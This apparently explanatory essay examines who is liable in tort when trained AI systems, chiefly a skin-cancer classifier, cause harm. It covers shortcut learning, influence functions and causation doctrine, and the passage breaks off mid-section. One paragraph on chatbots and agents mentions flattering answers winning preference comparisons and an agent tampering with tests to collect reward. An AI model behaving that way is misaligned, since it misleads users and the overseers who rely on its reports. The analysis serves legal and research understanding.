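# Liability for AI behaviour learned from training feedback

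## How does a system come to behave in a way nobody programmed, and what must a claimant prove?

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, determines who must compensate a person harmed by AI behaviour that came from training and that no programmer wrote. Such a system usually involves three groups. The developer is a firm that trains a model or builds a system on one, the deployer is a firm or person that puts the system to use, and labellers supply the answers, ratings or corrections from which it learns. An injured person may have a claim against any of them, but not against the software. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* that neither national nor international law recognises an AI system as a legal person.

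The rules for such claims in American, English and European Union law developed around people who acted carelessly and factories that made dangerous goods. They apply fairly easily to ordinary software, where an investigator can usually find the line of code behind a bad output and the person who wrote it. They are harder to apply to a trained system, because it has no such line.

### A written rule and a learned one

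Take a program that receives a photograph of a mole or other skin lesion and answers "malignant" or "benign". Dermatologists already have a checklist for this job, the ABCD rule, which stands for asymmetry, border, colour and dermoscopic structures (patterns such as dots and streaks that show up under a magnifying instrument, the dermatoscope). McGill, Khreis and Radaideh (2026), in *A Machine Vision Approach to Preliminary Skin Lesion Assessments*, turned the checklist into code. Their program gives a lesion four scores and adds them up:

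total = 1.3 × A + 0.1 × B + 0.5 × C + 0.5 × D

A is the number of axes, up to two, across which the two halves of the lesion don't match. B is the number of places around the edge, out of eight, where the brightness changes abruptly. C is the number of distinct colours, up to six, and D is the number of structures present, up to four. A total below 4.75 means benign, a total above 5.45 means malignant, and anything between is suspicious.

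Suppose a lesion is lopsided along one axis, has an abrupt border all the way round, and shows three colours and two structures. It scores 1.3 + 0.8 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 4.6, and the program classifies it as benign. If the lesion was in fact a melanoma, the weight given to the border is an obvious place to start the dispute. The border was about as bad as it could be, but it added only 0.8 to the total because the clinicians who derived the formula gave it a weight of 0.1. With a weight of 0.2, the total would have been 5.4 and the program would have classified the lesion as suspicious. A lawyer can ask who chose 0.1, on what evidence, and whether a careful person would have chosen it.

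McGill and colleagues also trained a neural network on the photographs themselves. A neural network calculates its output through a long chain of multiplications and additions using adjustable numbers called weights. Nobody programmed this one with rules about borders or colours. It learned from 1,000 labelled examples, each a photograph paired with its diagnosis, half of them malignant and half benign. Training on labelled examples by repeatedly reducing the error between output and label is called supervised learning. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, the network had about 3.2 million weights, compared with four in the checklist.

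The network classified 78.5% of the test photographs correctly and caught 86.5% of the malignant lesions. The best classifier working from the ABCD scores reached 59.5%. That classifier had learned its own way of combining the scores, so its result does not test the fixed formula, and a thousand photographs is a small set. Still, gaps of this sort are why developers largely gave up writing such rules by hand. The same researchers also adapted a different network from one already trained on everyday photographs, and it caught only 4% of the malignant lesions. Both networks had the same pictures and labels, so the labels alone did not determine how either would behave.

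### One correction, worked by hand

Training repeats a short cycle. The model makes a prediction, and the training program compares it with the label and shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Error feedback is the measure of how wrong the output was, which the program uses to work out how to adjust the weights.

A model with two weights is enough to show the arithmetic. Let two numbers describe each photograph, the first for how irregular the border is and the second for how many centimetres of ruler are visible beside the lesion. (Doctors often lay a small ruler there.) A malignant lesion with a border score of 1 and two centimetres of ruler gives the input (1, 2), and its label is 1, where a benign lesion would have 0. Both weights start at 0. The model multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results to get a sum s, and turns s into a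 probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Here s is 0, so the prediction is 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss. The error is the label minus the prediction, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The adjustment follows this rule:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × error × input

The learning rate sets the size of the step. At 0.1, the two weights become:

- border: 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05
- ruler: 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1

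The new weights are (0.05, 0.1). For the same photograph, the sum is now 0.05 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.25, and the prediction rises to about 0.56, closer to the label.

People chose the photograph, the label, the learning rate and the way of measuring error, but nobody chose the weights of 0.05 and 0.1, which were calculated from those choices. The ruler has twice the weight of the border only because its number happened to be 2.

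A real network does the same with millions of weights. It starts from the pixels, so a ruler can affect the calculation even if nobody listed rulers as something to measure. McGill and colleagues ran their network through its training photographs ten times. Systems for clinics use far more material, with hundreds of thousands or even millions of labelled images according to Stanford University (2024). Training produces a learned hypothesis, a rule nobody wrote that maps inputs to outputs and is stored in numerical weights.

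### Two rules that fit the same photographs

Clinicians measure the lesions that worry them (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026, *CAMEO*), so rulers appear more often in archived photographs of malignant lesions, for reasons unrelated to how the lesions look. Suppose, for simplicity, that every malignant photograph in the training set shows both an irregular border and a ruler, and that no benign photograph shows either. A rule based on the border and a rule based on the ruler would then both fit every label.

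| Photograph | Irregular border? | Ruler? | Border rule | Ruler rule | True diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, malignant | yes | yes | malignant | malignant | malignant |
| Training, benign | no | no | benign | benign | benign |
| New patient | yes | no | malignant | benign | malignant |

Both rules have zero error on the training photographs, so error feedback cannot favour one over the other. Testing on photographs held back from the same archive cannot distinguish them either, since rulers accompany the cancers there too. The rules can also tie when neither is perfect. If 80 of 100 malignant photographs contain a ruler, and a somewhat different 80 show an irregular border, each rule misses 20 cancers.

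A patient has a melanoma with an irregular border and sends in a photograph with no ruler in it. A classifier that has learned to identify melanomas by the presence of a ruler labels it benign, even though doctors labelled every training photograph correctly, and treatment begins a year late.

The ruler is a weaker clue in real archives. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used 21,654 images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, a public archive. By a count the paper calls very rough, 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones contained some sort of measure. If that count holds for the whole archive, about 23% of the photographs with a ruler show cancer, against 10.5% of all the photographs. That difference is too small to support a diagnosis, but the networks still learned to use the ruler because even a weak clue lowers the error a little.

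The same archive contained a stronger false clue, this time for benign lesions. About half of the benign images contained a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones did, and an ordinary network learned to treat the patch as a sign of a harmless lesion. Rieger and colleagues then added a training penalty for relying on patches. On test images without patches, the network's F1 score, which counts both missed cancers and false alarms, rose from 0.56 to 0.61. The gain is modest, but it matters for the law that a developer could do something about the patches once somebody had noticed them.

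Inspecting a trained network can partly reveal which rule it has learned. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a single unit in a skin-lesion network that responds to measurement scale bars, which the network used slightly more for "melanoma" than for other answers. Such a small difference is probably typical, since a trained network combines many clues and seldom relies on one. Inspection is also limited as proof. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) examines models that give the same answer using different features, and warns that measures of which features mattered are not conclusive evidence that the models' mechanisms differ.

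Models that perform equally well in testing may behave differently on real patients. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare this to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many equally correct solutions. A thousand labels leave many possible values for 3.2 million weights. The researchers trained ten copies of a skin-condition classifier that differed only in the random numbers used to start the last stage of training. Accuracy within particular skin types varied more from copy to copy than overall accuracy did. For most skin types, this could have been chance. For one of the darker types, the variation looked more systematic (p = 0.03), though the researchers treat the result as exploratory.

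For the larger experiment, reported in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models on CT scans, X-rays, blood-cell pictures, breast ultrasounds and retinal scans. They made fifty copies of each kind of model, again changing only the random start of the last layer. In the main comparison, the copies of each kind were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, with two exceptions. Yet they disagreed on 1.2% of the samples in one blood-cell set-up and 50% in one breast-ultrasound set-up. A sample counts as a disagreement even if only one of the fifty copies dissents, so the 50% figure makes the conflict look worse than it was. Still, for some patients the diagnosis depended on a random number that no one had any reason to think about.

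### Chatbots and agents

Chatbots learn from a looser kind of label. A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then collects preference feedback, meaning ratings or comparisons of the model's answers. Typically a labeller sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one, though in many systems another AI model does part of this work from written guidelines. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual formula, a one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning the comparison. The developer then adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, can learn from a reward for finishing. If the task is to repair a program and the repaired program passes its tests, training makes the steps that led there more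 probable, whether or not anyone has looked at them. Both methods can teach a system something unintended, as with the ruler. An answer that flatters the reader may win as many comparisons as a correct one, and an agent that tampers with the tests can collect the same reward as one that repairs the program.

### What the patient must prove

Lawyers distinguish programmed from unprogrammed output in much the same way as engineers. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's 2026 statement of how existing English law is likely to apply, defines AI as "technology that is autonomous". The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that this means technology that can generate outputs nobody determined or programmed in advance. That definition covers the trained network but not the ABCD program.

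This distinction matters because, according to Meghan Higgins of the law firm Pinsent Masons, existing systems typically assign responsibility to the person or company whose voluntary action or inaction caused the harm. The patient with the missed melanoma therefore has to identify a voluntary action or inaction that led to the ruler rule.

One route is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by falling below the required standard, that the breach caused the harm, and that harm of that kind was foreseeable. English and American courts divide these elements slightly differently, but the substance is similar.

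Duty is the easiest element to establish. It depends on the relationship between the defendant and the people its conduct may hurt, and a clinic owes its patients a duty of care whatever instruments it uses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports the Taskforce's view that, in many cases, AI will simply count as a tool of those who control it. Whether a developer separated from the patient by several contracts also owes a duty depends heavily on the facts. The same question would arise if the developer had sold the ABCD program, so duty does not depend on whether anyone chose the system's behaviour.

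The checklist and the network differ on breach. For the checklist, the claimant can examine the choice of 0.1 as the border weight. Nobody decided that the network should treat rulers as a sign of cancer, so the claimant has to examine decisions further from the harm. Somebody decided which photographs to collect, whether to crop out the rulers, and what tests to run before release, and the clinic decided to accept photographs that patients take at home. Any of these decisions may have been careless, but the claimant must show which one was, and the software's workings may be opaque even to its developers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also records this difficulty.

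To prove causation, a claimant in a civil case must first meet the but-for test by showing that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the breach. With the checklist, the claimant can do this in a minute by replacing 0.1 with 0.2 and adding up again, which makes the lesion come out as suspicious. With the network, the claimant needs to know how a carefully trained network would have classified this photograph, and somebody has to train one to find out.

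Given the results of Lockfisch and colleagues, even that is not enough, because a single retrained network might differ from the original by luck. If an expert trains fifty networks with the rulers cropped out and 45 of them detect the melanoma, the patient can say that careful training would probably have caught it. If only 20 do, the patient may well lose on causation, even against a developer who was plainly careless. The expert should also train fifty more networks with the rulers left in. If 45 of those also detect the melanoma, the rulers did not cause the miss, and the developer happened to release one of the few networks that fail to detect it.

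Foreseeability depends on how narrowly one describes the harm. Every developer of a skin classifier can foresee that it will miss some cancers; the network that McGill and colleagues trained missed 13.5% of them. It was much harder to foresee that a classifier would miss cancers photographed without a ruler before anyone had looked for this, and it is easier now that researchers have published on it. A developer who trains a system can sometimes claim not to have foreseen what it does, whereas one who writes a rule can hardly claim this about what the rule plainly provides. Foreseeability is therefore the issue on which it helps a defendant most that nobody chose the behaviour.

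The patient can also claim under product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. This is a form of strict liability, meaning liability that does not depend on fault. It is narrower than the rules that make whoever runs a dangerous activity pay when the danger materialises, because the claimant must prove a defect. In European law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. At first sight, the claimant therefore does not need to show that anyone chose the behaviour, since a classifier that misses melanomas whenever there is no ruler in the picture is unsafe however it came to do so.

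The choice also matters when one asks what the product should have been like instead. No classifier catches every cancer, so one missed melanoma does not prove a defect, and the claimant needs some standard of comparison. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe a mainly American approach that compares the product with a reasonable alternative design that would have avoided or limited a foreseeable risk. For the checklist, that design could be a different number, but for the network it would be a different way of training, and nobody knows how safe the result is until somebody has tried it.

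Lerch (2023), in *All Agents Created Equal?*, approaches the same difficulty from software engineering. Engineers can judge a rule-based program by checking its implementation (how it works) against its specification (what it should do). A learned rule only approximates the behaviour its developer wants. Lerch therefore suggests that the law may hold written rules to a stricter standard where safety is at stake and tolerate some inaccuracy in learned ones. If so, the developer who wrote down 0.1 would be more exposed to liability than the developer who let training find the weights. This is a doctrinal argument, and a court could just as well decide that patients are entitled to the same safety from both.

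The remaining element, damage, does not depend on anyone's choice, and the progression of the patient's cancer is a personal injury. Whether the AI system is part of a tangible product may matter more. England's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but the Taskforce thought it unlikely to cover an AI system that is not part of a tangible product, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's account of the draft statement. A patient whose doctor used a dermatoscope with the classifier built in could rely on the Act, but a patient who uploaded a photograph to the same classifier on a website would probably have to prove negligence.

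Either way, the claimant must connect the defect to the late treatment, so the retraining experiment is relevant here too. Fernández Llorca and colleagues studied hypothetical accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They found that even if the defendant cooperated and handed over the documentation, training data and logs, an expert could have considerable difficulty proving fault or defect and its link to the harm. They concluded that the law should lighten the victim's burden of proof.

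## Can a harmful output be traced to particular labels or corrections?

An expert with access to the training data can sometimes show that a group of labels led to a harmful output. It is much harder to show that one particular label did, because a model learns from thousands of examples and may give the same answer without any one of them. Training data attribution methods estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a particular output.

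### Training again without the suspect label

The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining. The expert deletes one labelled example, retrains the model on the rest, and runs the patient's photograph through both the original and retrained models. If the answer changes from benign to malignant, the deleted example looks like a but-for cause of the missed melanoma.

A court would want the expert to correct the label and retrain the model, because a careful labeller would have labelled the photograph correctly rather than discarded it. Most research instead measures the effect of deleting an example, which can give a different result.

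Chance also affects the comparison. Lockfisch and colleagues found that copies of a model trained on identical data disagree about some patients, so one changed answer may not result from deleting the label. Testing each of the 1,000 labels behind the skin network of McGill and colleagues, with fifty copies each time, would take 50,000 training runs. A laboratory might manage that for a small network. For large language models, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) say in *DATE-LM* that leave-one-out testing takes a prohibitive amount of computation and that even approximate versions need hundreds of retrained models.

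*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes the linear datamodelling score as a practical substitute for a more exact test of attribution methods. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data and check how well a method's scores match the results. This measures how well the method works, but does not by itself identify which labels or corrections caused a harmful output.

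### Estimating the effect by formula

Influence functions estimate the result of leave-one-out retraining from the finished model. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, write the score of training example i as:

influence of i = ∇fᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's error on example i, and its gradient, ∇ℓᵢ, lists how that error would change if each weight rose slightly. The quantity f is whatever the expert wants to explain, such as the malignancy score for the patient's photograph, and ∇f lists how f would change with each weight. The ᵀ means that the expert multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training error curves as the weights move. Where it curves steeply, removing one example moves the weights little, because a larger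 move would sharply raise the error on the other examples. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this. Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in f if example i were removed.

For example, a model with a single weight gives every photograph the same malignancy score. It learns from five photographs, four labelled benign (0) and one labelled malignant (1). If the error is half the squared difference between score and label, the best score is the average, 0.2. Raising the weight raises the score by the same amount, so ∇f is 1. The curvature H is also 1, and the gradient for a benign photograph is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2. The influence is therefore 1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. Dividing by five gives an estimate, without retraining, that deleting one benign photograph would raise the score by 0.04. Deleting the photograph and retraining gives a score of 0.25, a rise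 of 0.05, which is close to the estimate.

Koh and Liang brought this formula from statistics into machine learning in 2017. It is hard to compute because H has one entry for every pair of weights, or about ten trillion entries for a network of 3.2 million weights. According to *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026), Koh and Liang estimated the necessary product by random sampling, which later researchers found could be unreliable in deep networks. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and describes its curvature with two much smaller matrices. This let them apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights.

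Better computing would not fix another problem with the formula, which assumes that training has stopped at the bottom of a bowl-shaped error surface. Neural networks usually stop elsewhere. Researchers adjust H to make the calculation work, but the adjustment changes what the score means. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats the score as a measure of how the trained model responds when an example gets more weight, not as a direct prediction of what retraining without that example would produce. The mathematics does not support presenting the score in court as proof of but-for causation.

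### Cheap enough to run, but is it right?

Computing requirements are becoming less of an obstacle to tracing. For a model with 32 billion weights, the gradient of a single training example takes up 62.4 gigabytes, so storing the gradients for a million examples would take about 62 petabytes. Heo and colleagues compressed each gradient to about 116 kilobytes, reducing the total to roughly 116 gigabytes. At their speed of 0.247 seconds per example, one high-end graphics processor could process a million examples in under three days, plus some preparation time.

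Accuracy is harder to establish at this size. Repeatedly retraining a 32-billion-weight model would have taken too much computation, so Heo and colleagues checked whether their compressed scores ranked examples in the same order as the fuller EK-FAC calculation. They compared scores with actual retraining only on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, where methods that agreed more closely with EK-FAC also tended to predict retraining better. That is encouraging, but a claimant suing over a current chatbot would have to extrapolate from the GPT-2 result.

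The most careful check so far also used small models. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained each model twice, once on all the text and once without the sentences that contained a particular feature, such as a grammatical construction or a pair of names like Paris and France. When only the model trained on all the text got a test item right, the researchers knew the removed sentences had made the difference. They then tested whether influence functions would identify those sentences.

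The results varied widely by feature. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the right construction. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30%, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the best figures were 35% with one body of text and 26% with another. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were not simply mistakes, because they were loosely relevant. A sentence about a boy hurting his knee, for example, may well help a model learn "hurt himself". Such sentences would still be a poor basis for holding a named labeller responsible, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn of "unwarranted blame". The project took 1,730 GPU-hours, including failed runs, and trained each model with only one random start.

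Tracing is similarly difficult in larger models. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and tested how well several methods could find them, using models with one and eight billion weights. A score of 1 means that a method ranked every unsafe example above all the others. For the eight-billion-weight model, the best gradient-based method scored 0.63. Its score fell to 0.37 when the researchers added conversations in which an assistant politely refused a toxic request, because it ranked many of the refusals as unsafe. WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful content from the text alone, stayed at about 0.82. In a lawsuit, a court relying on the gradient-based method would often have blamed labellers who had done their job properly.

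An expert can still use attribution to choose which examples to investigate, then test the suspicion by retraining without them. Jiao and colleagues also removed the 30 examples that the same gradient-based method ranked as most suspect and retrained the model, which became safer.

### When the correction is a score

The influence-function formula fits preference feedback fairly well, because an expert can treat every comparison behind the reward model as a training example. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, did this with 15,000 comparisons and a reward model built on a language model with eight billion weights. They switched 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers and, in a separate test, 4.17% to favour flattering ones. Influence functions found the switched labels better than the alternatives they tried, including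 asking GPT-4o. The method needed a set of trustworthy comparisons to measure harm against, so an expert would first have to persuade the court that those comparisons were sound.

Labels are harder to trace to the chatbot's answers than to the reward model, because the chatbot learns by reinforcement learning, trying out answers that the reward model scores. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) notes that attribution therefore links labels to the reward model, not directly to the chatbot. The calculation is more straightforward with direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves, without a reward model. A claimant's chance of tracing a harmful answer may therefore depend on which training method the developer chose.

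Reinforcement learning also lacks the fixed training data that all the methods above assume. Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, point out that each sample changes the system, which then produces the data for the next round. If a tester had not rewarded one bad answer on Monday, the chatbot would have tried different answers on Tuesday. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define leave-one-out for this setting as removing one use of a sample and replaying everything after it, including the later data collection. On two simulated walking robots, their estimates of this effect had correlations of only 0.19 and 0.22 with the results of actual retraining, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was better than the older method they compared it with, but the test covered only two rounds of training. In a simulated moon landing, they also found samples that looked harmful at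 first but proved helpful over a longer period.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested the idea by planting a habit with a known cause in a language model of 1.5 billion weights. The model received a large bonus when it answered the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". In a closely matched earlier set-up, retraining without the rewarded answers cut the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing an equal number of random answers changed nothing. Retraining without the rewarded answers as a group therefore confirmed that they caused the habit.

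The attribution scores did much worse. Ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, without considering the habit, did as well as or better than the best targeted method in two of three runs. The scores identified which steps had changed the model but not which answers within a step had taught it the habit. When Nautiyal scored individual answers, the results differed between runs, and in one case a fresh set of answers from the same model reversed the finding. An opposing expert could therefore repeat the analysis and reach the opposite conclusion in good faith.

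### Four wrong labels

Even perfect attribution would leave a problem with the but-for test. The problem is easiest to see in a simple classifier that stores labelled photographs and gives each new photograph the majority label among the five most similar stored ones.

A patient sends in a photograph of a melanoma, and a classifier labels it by majority vote among its five nearest neighbours in the training data. All five are malignant, but four different people each mislabelled one as benign, so the classifier answers "benign" by four votes to one. The next nearest photographs are all malignant and correctly labelled. If an expert deletes one mislabelled photograph, the next nearest replaces it and the vote becomes three to two, so the answer is still "benign". Correcting that photograph's label instead gives the same result.

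| Wrong labels removed or corrected | Benign votes | Malignant votes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | benign |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | benign |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | malignant |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | malignant |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | malignant |

Each of the four labellers who erred can truthfully tell the court that the classifier would have missed the melanoma anyway. Leave-one-out testing supports them, since the output stays the same whichever one of their labels the expert removes. Yet if all four had labelled correctly, the vote would have been five to nil for "malignant". Lawyers call this harm overdetermined because there were more wrong labels than were needed to cause it.

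The result also depends on what the expert measures. Removing one wrong label leaves the answer unchanged but cuts the benign share of the vote from 80% to 60%. An influence score based on that share would give every wrong label some weight. Such a score is therefore better evidence that a label contributed to the harm than that the harm would not have happened without it.

Real language models have this kind of redundancy too. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia, and it learned about 660 of the facts that the text supported. They then removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, and trained again. The new model failed on 261 of those facts but still got around 400 right, although the search probably missed some sentences and a model can guess some capitals from other clues.

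### What courts do with overdetermined harm

English law addresses cases like the four labels through a rule called material contribution to damage, leaving aside for now whether the patient could sue a labeller at all. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce describes the rule as applying where several parties have each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no contribution was necessary or sufficient on its own. The claimant can then succeed by showing that a party materially contributed. Mandagere's *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) adds that the rule applies only if the damage would not have occurred without the wrongdoers' combined conduct. The four labels meet this condition, since correcting all of them changes the output. The Taskforce saw no reason in principle why courts could not apply the rule to AI, although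 its statement does not bind them.

*What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) recounts the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one of them run with AI, that negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. If neither discharge would have crossed the threshold alone, each plant is actually a but-for cause. The example would need a third plant to match the structure of the melanoma case, with any two of the three enough to do the damage.

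The rule needs more than one wrongdoer, and this requirement can decide a labelling case. Suppose that three of the four labellers who wrongly chose "benign" made a mistake that any careful dermatologist might have made, and only the fourth was careless. Correcting the careless label still leaves the vote at three to two for "benign", so the patient loses because there is no group of wrongdoers whose combined conduct changed the output. If two were careless, correcting both labels changes the output to "malignant", and the claim survives.

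Under this rule, the claimant must still prove that each label contributed something. In *Holmes v Poeton Holdings* (2023), a worker developed Parkinson's disease after long exposure to an industrial solvent. Deka Chambers' *Indivisible Injury and the Material Contribution Test* (2023) reports that the Court of Appeal accepted that material contribution can apply to an indivisible injury, one whose severity does not depend on the total exposure. But the court overturned the earlier decision for the worker because the evidence did not prove the causal link. A claimant can show contribution by counting votes when there are five stored photographs, but with millions of weights the proof depends on scores of the quality described above.

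English courts have a more generous rule for cases where science cannot establish the cause. In *Fairchild*, where nobody could tell which exposure to asbestos had caused a cancer, it was enough that the defendant had materially increased the risk. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) distinguishes this rule from material contribution. The Taskforce suggests that the opacity of AI might lead a court to adopt a similar rule. The comparison is not entirely convincing for a small classifier, because an expert can retrain it without the label to see whether the harmful output still occurs, and no such test is possible for a worker's exposure to asbestos. The comparison is stronger for a large chatbot if retraining is too expensive for any claimant.

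American law has approached the problem through the "substantial factor" test. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, conduct is ordinarily not a substantial factor if the harm would have happened without it. There is an exception where two forces were at work and each was enough by itself to cause the harm, as when two fires merge and burn down a house. Read literally, neither the rule nor the exception helps the patient, because the classifier would still have erred if any one label had been removed, and no single label was enough to cause the error.

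The *Restatement (Third)* of 2010 helps with its example of three people who each carelessly lean on a parked car, which rolls off a mountain. The weight of any two would have been enough and the weight of one would not, and all three count as causes. This reasoning draws on a test that Richard Wright developed in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), which asks whether the conduct was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. The first three wrong labels together guarantee a benign majority, so they form a sufficient set. Without the first label, the other two are not enough, so the first is a necessary element of that set. The same reasoning applies to each of the four wrong labels, so all four are causes.

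This test gives the intuitive answer for five photographs, but it may include too much when a model learns from a hundred thousand. Almost any example that pushed the model towards "benign", even a correctly labelled one, belongs to some set that was just sufficient to produce that answer. This doesn't matter for correct labels, because the people who supplied them did nothing wrong. For careless labels, the *Restatement (Third)* excludes liability if the contribution to such a set was trivial. One label out of a hundred thousand may well be trivial, unlike one vote out of five. If so, the patient may have no labeller to sue, even though the labellers' errors together caused the harm.

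### The errors behind the errors

A patient can often avoid this difficulty by suing the developer for not checking the labels. The court then compares the actual classifier with the one that would have resulted from proper checking, which might have changed several labels at once.

Suppose that a careful developer would have had a second dermatologist review every label, and that this reviewer would have caught each of the four errors with a probability of one half, independently of the others. The model's output would have changed to "malignant" if the reviewer had caught at least two. The chance of that is 11 in 16, or 69%, so the patient proves causation on the balance of probabilities. If the reviewer would have caught each error with a probability of only 30%, the chance falls to 35%, and the patient loses. This approach requires measuring how good the review would have been, but not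 deciding which of the four labels was responsible.

Wrong labels are common enough to make such checks worthwhile. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. The estimate was at least 6% for the validation set of ImageNet, a well-known image collection. Software flagged suspicious labels, and people who checked them confirmed about half as errors. Min and colleagues found a similar proportion in real preference feedback, where human annotators judged 47 of 100 comparisons flagged by their method in a public dataset to be mislabelled. That figure covers only flagged comparisons, so it is a poor guide to the error rate of the whole dataset. People are also more likely to disagree about preferences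 than about which animal a picture shows.

Still, four wrong neighbours are surprising at rates like these. If 6% of malignant photographs had a wrong label and the errors were independent, at least three of any five neighbours would be wrong only about once in 500 cases. At 3.3%, it would be about once in 2,900. When several similar photographs all have the same wrong label, a common cause is more likely than chance. Perhaps everyone was following a written guideline to mark small, evenly coloured lesions as benign, or the labelling screen had "benign" selected by default.

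Such a common cause is very useful to the claimant. Correcting the guideline would change all four labels together, so the guideline is a but-for cause even though none of the labels is. Claimants can probably find similar common causes in preference feedback. Nautiyal cites Blank and colleagues (2026), who found that chatbots' tendency to flatter users comes from influences spread thinly across the whole set of comparisons, and that filtering it out would mean discarding much of the data. Looking for a single responsible comparison would be pointless there, but a court could examine an instruction that led hundreds of labellers to prefer agreeable answers.

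### Records and the courtroom

An expert can test these explanations only if the developer kept the right records. A useful label log shows who gave each label and when, what they saw, and whether anyone later changed the label. It also identifies the version of the guidelines in force at the time, so the developer has to keep the old versions. Without them, the expert cannot tell a careless labeller from a conscientious one who followed bad instructions.

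To repeat the training, the expert also needs the exact data and their order, the code and settings, the random starting numbers, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at various stages. Checkpoints let the expert find when a behaviour appeared and retrain from shortly before that point, which may take much less computation than starting again. In reinforcement learning, the system generates its own training data, so the developer would also have to keep the answers that the system tried, each answer's score, and the step at which training used it. In Nautiyal's study, the training logs held only hashes, which are short codes computed from the answers, so the analysis of individual answers had to use newly generated ones instead of the ones that had trained the model.

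Poor records can hurt the developer more than the claimant. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a shipping company had failed to measure its crew's exposure to noise. The English Court of Appeal held that where a defendant's breach of duty makes the facts hard to prove, the court should judge the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce suggested courts could do the same when a developer should have recorded certain inputs and did not. A&O Shearman lists record-keeping among the practical safeguards for firms that may face AI claims. The principle depends on a duty to keep the record, so it may not help where no reasonable developer would have stored the data. Some legislatures go further and let courts presume causation, as the European Union's new product rules do in certain cases.

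Courts have had little opportunity to rule on attribution evidence. Mandagere observed in July 2026 that very few cases on AI harm had reached them, and no well-known judgment relies on an influence score. The Taskforce expects experts to fill gaps in the evidence by experiment, which could include the retraining described here. In American federal courts, the judge must first decide whether an expert's method is reliable. Since *Daubert v Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges have considered whether others can test the method, how often it errs, and whether specialists generally accept it. An influence score would be hard to defend on the last two points, because its error rate depends so heavily on the test. For facts, the best method that Jiao and colleagues tried on an eight-billion-weight model nearly always ranked a relevant example first, whereas at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked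 sentences in the study by Sindlinger and colleagues mentioned both halves of the fact. A retraining experiment with many copies is easier to defend, because the opposing expert can repeat it and the spread among the copies directly measures the uncertainty.

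## Which of the people and firms that supplied the feedback can be held liable?

Suppose the evidence does lead back to one wrong label. A labeller working from home for a labelling firm marked a photograph of another patient's melanoma as benign. The firm sold the labels to a developer, which had written the labelling guidelines. The developer's engineer merged three labellers' answers for each photograph into one, and the developer trained a medical image model on the result. A second firm adapted the model into a skin-cancer tool and sold it to a hospital. Doctors there tap "agree" or "disagree" under each diagnosis, and their ratings help to train the next version.

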